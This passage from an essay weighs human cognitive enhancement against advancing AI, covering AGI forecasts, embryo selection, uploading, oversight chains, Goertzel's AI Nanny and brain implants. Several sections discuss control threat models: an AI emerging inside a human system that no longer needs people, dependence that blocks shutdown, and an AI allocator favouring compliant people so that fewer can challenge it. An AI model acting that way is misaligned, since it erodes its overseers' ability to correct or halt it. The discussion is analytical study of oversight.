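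The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more demanding milestone. The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. The dates in the table assume this happens. "Superforecasters" are people with unusually good records of prediction.

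| Forecast made in 2026 | Year | Age the child reaches that year |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, if AI progresses at 75% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027* | Mid-2027 | Not yet born |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 | Under 1 |
| AGI, experts' 25% point | 2039 | 12 |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | 20 |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | 23 |
| AGI, experts' 75% point | 2065 | 38 |

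These forecasts are closer than their dates make them look, because AI could take over programming years before it outperformed good lawyers and teachers. The faster forecasts also depend on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down.

The slower forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Institute's panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time human experts need. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

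If the fast forecasters are right, AI will do nearly all the programming at AI companies before the child starts school. On slower forecasts, she has a reasonable chance of growing up before AGI arrives, but she'll be a 20-year-old with a small advantage. If every baby born from 2027 onwards came from a selected embryo, people in their twenties in 2057 would have the extra 2.4 points. Assuming equal numbers of people at every age from 20 to 79, they would make up a sixth of adults and raise the adult average by 0.4 points.

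The physicist Stephen Hawking recommended genetic engineering to help people keep up with AI. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, replied that doing this through the birth cycle would be "absurdly slow". But a child selected in 2001 would be about 24 now, and AGI on the Institute's definition still hasn't arrived. People could use Kurzweil's argument in any decade as a reason not to start. It is stronger in 2026, though, because AI is much closer to human performance than it was in 2001.

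Other methods could act sooner than embryo selection. A drug works within hours and brain stimulation within days, though their known benefits are small and may be temporary. Another year of education may help as much as embryo selection, and it works on people who are already alive. Kurzweil thought that gene therapy for adults, which nobody had mastered, would also fall behind AI.

### Could enhanced people keep up?

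The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, describes "Cyborgs", people who would add components to their brains until they became godlike machines themselves. He expects opponents of such machines to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and a machine. The reason, as de Garis explains in *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (2012), is the enormous computing capacity of ordinary matter. His example is a cubic millimetre of sand:

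1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection signals up to 10 times a second. That makes 10¹⁶ bits a second.
2. The sand contains roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms.
3. If each atom stored one bit and could switch every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the sand would process about 8 × 10³⁴ bits a second.
4. That is about 8 × 10¹⁸ times the brain's rate.

If Ana could connect her brain to such a grain, her neurons would do less than a quintillionth of the processing.

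The calculation gives a physical limit, which may be very far from anything engineers can build. De Garis expected devices to store one bit per atom by about 2020, so that a handheld object could hold 10²⁴ bits. A phone with a terabyte of storage holds about 8 × 10¹² bits, less than a hundred-billionth of that. De Garis admitted in 2008 that the best supercomputers already came close to his estimate of the brain's speed but were far from intelligent.

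A small share of the processing needn't mean a small share of the control, either. The House of Commons has 650 members, roughly 0.001% of the UK's population of about 69 million, but they vote on everyone's laws. However, ministers often struggle to control officials who know more than they do, and it could be similarly hard for Ana's neurons to control a computer that did nearly all her thinking.

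Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines, but he concedes much of de Garis's argument. In 2001 he wrote that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He expected the biological part to become trivial eventually. He now expects the connection during the 2030s, so if the end date still holds, people would keep up for 10 to 20 years. This doesn't seem to trouble him, because he regards AI as a product of human intelligence and the next step in evolution. His view is more comforting to someone who wants civilization to continue than to someone who wants Ana to run her own life.

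The speed of neurons also limits cognitive enhancement. Suppose a tenth of the time Ana spends on a decision goes to work that only her neurons can do, and a computer does the rest instantly. She decides ten times as fast as before, and no further improvement to the computer can make her faster. To speed up more, she has to let the computer decide without her. A person merged with a computer would therefore either fall behind AI or gradually hand decisions over to it.

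Uploading would remove this bottleneck, since an upload has no biological neurons. Sotala and Yampolskiy judge it the most promising form of enhancement, partly for this reason and partly because researchers could record or change any part of an uploaded brain without surgery. They suggest uploading a research team and running it faster than everyone else. At 100 times normal speed, the team could do ten years of work on AI safety in about five weeks. The team would also have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

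Sotala and Yampolskiy expect uploading to help only for a while. Engineers could probably improve an AI more easily than a copied brain, which didn't evolve to be easy to modify. The roboticist Hans Moravec argues that uploads could stay competitive only by becoming very unlike humans. Employers might also make many copies of the most willing workers, until most uploads no longer minded deletion as long as another copy survived.

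AGI may arrive before uploading. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's analogy that it's much easier to work out aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. They also offer an analogy for the opposite view, that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

### Overseeing AI instead of competing with it

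People may not have to match AI's abilities. A chess arbiter who would lose to either player can still stop the game if one of them cheats. A defender of enhancement can argue that enhanced people would need only to understand AI, check its work or halt it. Extra intelligence would help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Halting AI depends more on power than on intelligence. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, estimate that the world has about 200 chip factories, so governments that agreed on a halt would know where to start. But closing the factories wouldn't remove existing computers. Dependence could be a bigger obstacle. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that people might be unable to reset an AGI they had come to rely on. Even a highly intelligent hospital director won't switch off an AI if the hospital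 can't treat patients without it. Nurses and doctors who can still work without AI may therefore do more to make a halt possible than people with higher IQs.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two prime numbers that multiply to 10,403, but anyone with a pencil can check that 101 × 103 works. Cognitive enhancement adds little to this kind of oversight because ordinary people can already do it. Pension advice is harder to check because a saver won't know how her fund did until she retires.

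Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong for checking a superintelligence through a chain of weaker systems. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, which would check one slightly more capable again, and so on. If the chain has ten links, each link works 95% of the time, and any failure breaks the chain, then the whole chain works about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If enhanced people could replace the two lowest links without adding errors of their own, that would rise to 66% (0.95⁸). Raising the reliability of each link to 99% would help much more, because the original ten-link chain would then work 90% of the time.

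Cognitive enhancement could matter most for understanding AI, because one person's idea about how to make AI safe could help everyone. But about one person in 1,000 already has an IQ above 146. An agency that recruited such people would gain far more than 2.4 IQ points, and it could start this year. Enhancement would add something new only if it made people more intelligent than anyone is now, and no current method does. Even very able overseers could suffer from automation bias, as trained pilots do.

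This defence of enhancement also assumes that AI doesn't become too powerful to oversee. Turchin and colleagues consider systems that include people as working parts, and warn of a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI emerges inside the system and no longer needs the people. They conclude that any such system would need an AI police force to prevent this. If so, enhancement wouldn't remove the need for a machine guardian.

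### Combining the two plans

Goertzel's Nanny could hold AI back while people improved themselves. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos, and the gains of 2.4 IQ points per generation added up, average IQ would rise by about 19 points over the Nanny's eight-generation term. The average person would then be about as intelligent as someone at the 90th percentile today. That would close only a small part of the gap with the Nanny, so people probably still could not supervise it.

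The Nanny might also use its mandate against threatening technologies to forbid the methods that could change this. It could permit embryo selection but ban uploading, because a fast team of uploads might find a way to overrule it. Goertzel hopes that some copies of himself will gradually fuse with powerful AI minds after the 200 years are up, so he seems to expect the largest enhancements to come after the Nanny. Designers could exempt enhancement from the ban and end the Nanny's term when people passed a test of their abilities, though the Nanny might be the only one able to mark the test.

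Turchin and colleagues discuss a closer combination of management and enhancement, an "AI king". This would be an uploaded person who runs much faster than everyone else and stops anyone from creating other AIs. They think this might keep the guardian's values human, but admit that the idea would be controversial. Much would depend on that person's ethics. The arrangement would enhance only one person, who would then manage billions of ordinary people.

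AI could also speed up research on enhancement, which would shorten the wait for some methods much more than for others. Suppose a genetic method needs 5 years of research, 10 years of trials and 20 years for the children to grow up. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls only from 35 years to 30.5. With the same speedup, a drug for adults that needs 5 years of research and 5 of trials would take 5.5 years instead of 10. AI might also increase the gain from embryo selection by improving the predictions behind it, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

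The same AI would probably speed up AI research too. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing research that reduces risk over research that increases it. A government could try this by giving enhancement researchers more computing power than AI developers. But it's hard to know which research reduces risk, and work on uploading might teach developers how to build an AGI first.

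A third combination, in which AI decides who gets enhancement, can bring paternalism back. Somebody has to make that decision while enhancement is scarce or risky, and a society that lets AI allocate medical care might let it allocate enhancement too. Suppose Ana wants a drug that improves her concentration but disturbs her sleep. The system is rationing the drug if it refuses her because supplies are short and other people would benefit more, but it is practicing hard paternalism if it refuses because it predicts that she'll regret taking the drug, even though she understands the risk.

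An AI system that decided who received cognitive enhancement drugs would also influence who became able to challenge it. This could happen without any plan to stay in charge. For example, the system might give priority to patients who had followed medical advice in the past, because they're more likely to take the drug correctly. The most enhancement would then go to the people least likely to question its decisions. A lottery would avoid this, as would giving everyone the same entitlement, as public schooling does.

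### An implant that runs an AI

Enhancement is hardest to distinguish from management when an AI runs inside someone's brain. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) describes a TED talk in which D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would resist brain chips at first, as they did smartphones, and then give in. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2017 called a human-machine merger "probably our best-case scenario" for surviving superhuman AI.

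An AI's decisions don't become the user's own just because it is implanted in her brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain, integrated gradually, might leave her roughly human, with her original values. A program very unlike a brain could change how the rest of her mind worked. Whether the decisions are her own also depends on who controls the extension.

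Suppose Ana's implant gives her a faint feeling of distaste whenever she looks at a fund with high fees. Experienced investors may feel much the same after years of practice. If she trained the implant on her own considered judgements, and only she can change it, the feeling is much like a skill, and "enhancement" seems the right word. But if a company decides which fees should feel distasteful, and can change that decision overnight, the implant is managing her choices. It would be harder to resist than one of Sunstein's choice engines, because its recommendation would feel like her own opinion.

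Switching the implant off for a month each year would show how much of her judgement she had kept without it. If it became too integrated with her brain to switch off safely, her unaided score, U1, would no longer have a clear meaning, and she would have to remain the company's customer. Her original consent would be a weak safeguard, especially if, as Phoenix predicts, she had agreed to the implant because she couldn't compete at work without one.
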